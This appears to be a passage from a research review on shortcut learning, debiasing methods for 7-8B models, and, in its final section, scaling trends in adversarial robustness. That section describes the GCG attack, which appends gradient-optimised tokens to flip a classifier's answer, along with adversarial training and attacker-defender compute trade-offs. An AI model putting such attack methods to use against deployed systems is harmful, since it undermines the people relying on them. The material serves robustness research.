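Wang and colleagues couldn't control the training data of GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and two smaller models, so they measured how often the topics of a question and of the model's answer appear in the same Wikipedia articles. The models were more confident and more consistent when the two often appeared together, even when the answer was wrong. But frequent co-occurrence is only a rough sign of a misleading association, and this part of the work doesn't compare models of different sizes within a family.

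### Debiasing models with billions of parameters

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, tested a new debiasing method on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. It has no bias model. Instead, a person writes one instruction that describes the right way to do the task and another that describes the shortcut. The training loss is

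$$L = L_0 + \lambda\,(L_{+} - \gamma L_{-})$$

where $L_0$ is the ordinary loss, $L_{+}$ the loss when the good instruction precedes the example, and $L_{-}$ the loss when the misleading one does. The minus sign discourages the model from reaching the correct answer by following the shortcut. They set $\gamma$ to 0.1, so this term has a small weight, and they use neither instruction at test time.

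In a toy task, every training example fits two rules: add 2 to the first number, or subtract 2 from the second. After ordinary fine-tuning, Llama followed the first rule in 65% of the test cases where the rules give different answers, and the second in 35%. With the new method, in at least 96% of cases it followed whichever rule the researchers described. Written instructions can therefore supply information missing from the data, which reweighting examples can't do.

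The gains on HANS are much smaller. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned both models on a small part of MNLI.

| Model | MNLI | HANS | HANS, not entailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.0 → 91.5 | 69.6 → 73.1 | 39.2 → 47.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 92.8 → 92.9 | 72.2 → 74.7 | 45.1 → 50.3 |

The method removed 12% of Llama's errors on HANS and 9% of Qwen's, smaller shares than the better methods removed for RoBERTa-base. Gao and colleagues used three random seeds but don't report how much the scores varied between them. If the scores vary as much as those of smaller models, three runs are barely enough to detect gains of this size.

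Llama and Qwen have surprisingly low scores before debiasing. RoBERTa-large has about a twentieth of their parameters, yet most researchers who fine-tuned it on all of MNLI got 76% to 82% on HANS. Llama and Qwen were fine-tuned on only part of MNLI, so their training data had fewer counterexamples. Their fine-tuning also updated only small added adapters, an approach that lowered HANS scores for BERT-large and RoBERTa-large too. The larger models' extra parameters did not make up for these differences.

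The method helped more on comments about gender, where a model has to recognize toxic language without treating words such as "woman" as a sign of it. The average F1 over both labels rose from 0.76 to 0.86 for Llama and from 0.71 to 0.82 for Qwen. Ordinary training on both instructions, without the minus sign, achieved more than half of these gains.

Changing a model's internal activity has so far helped less. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* reports that a 50% boost to the parts of Gemma 3 1B that process certain grammatical relations raised its HANS score from 52.3% to 54.9%.

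### Deliberate attacks

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) measured how a model's size affects its robustness to attackers who search for inputs that make it fail. They fine-tuned Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion, on tasks such as detecting spam. Their main attack, GCG, adds ten tokens (words or parts of words) to the end of a text and uses the model's gradients to find replacements for them that change the model's answer. They counted only texts that the model had classified correctly before the attack.

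Size alone did not reliably protect models from attack. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, it succeeded more often against a Pythia model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. When the task was to compare the lengths of two words, size made no difference. The results for Qwen2.5 were also mixed.

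Adversarial training helped models of every size. In each round, Howe and colleagues attacked the current model, added 200 attempted attacks, successful or not, to a pool, and trained the model on a mixture of attacked and ordinary texts. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack's success rate from above 90% to below 20%. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, but each round took so much more computation that they needed more overall.

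Larger models were also more robust to a modest change in the attack. When the added tokens came near the end of the text instead of at the very end, the larger models kept most of their robustness, while small models improved slowly or stopped improving. No model was reliably robust when the tokens came at the beginning.

The costs favor the attacker at any fixed size. Let $D$ be the computation spent on adversarial training and $A$ the computation an attacker needs to succeed 2% of the time. For Pythia on the spam task, the results roughly follow

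$$A \propto D^{\,s}, \qquad s < 1$$

If $s$ were 0.5, for example, a defender who used four times as much compute would only double the compute an attacker needs. Larger models help the defender, because they take more compute to attack for a given amount of defensive training. If that trend continued, a large enough model could eventually take more compute to attack than to defend, but none of the models in the experiments had reached that point.
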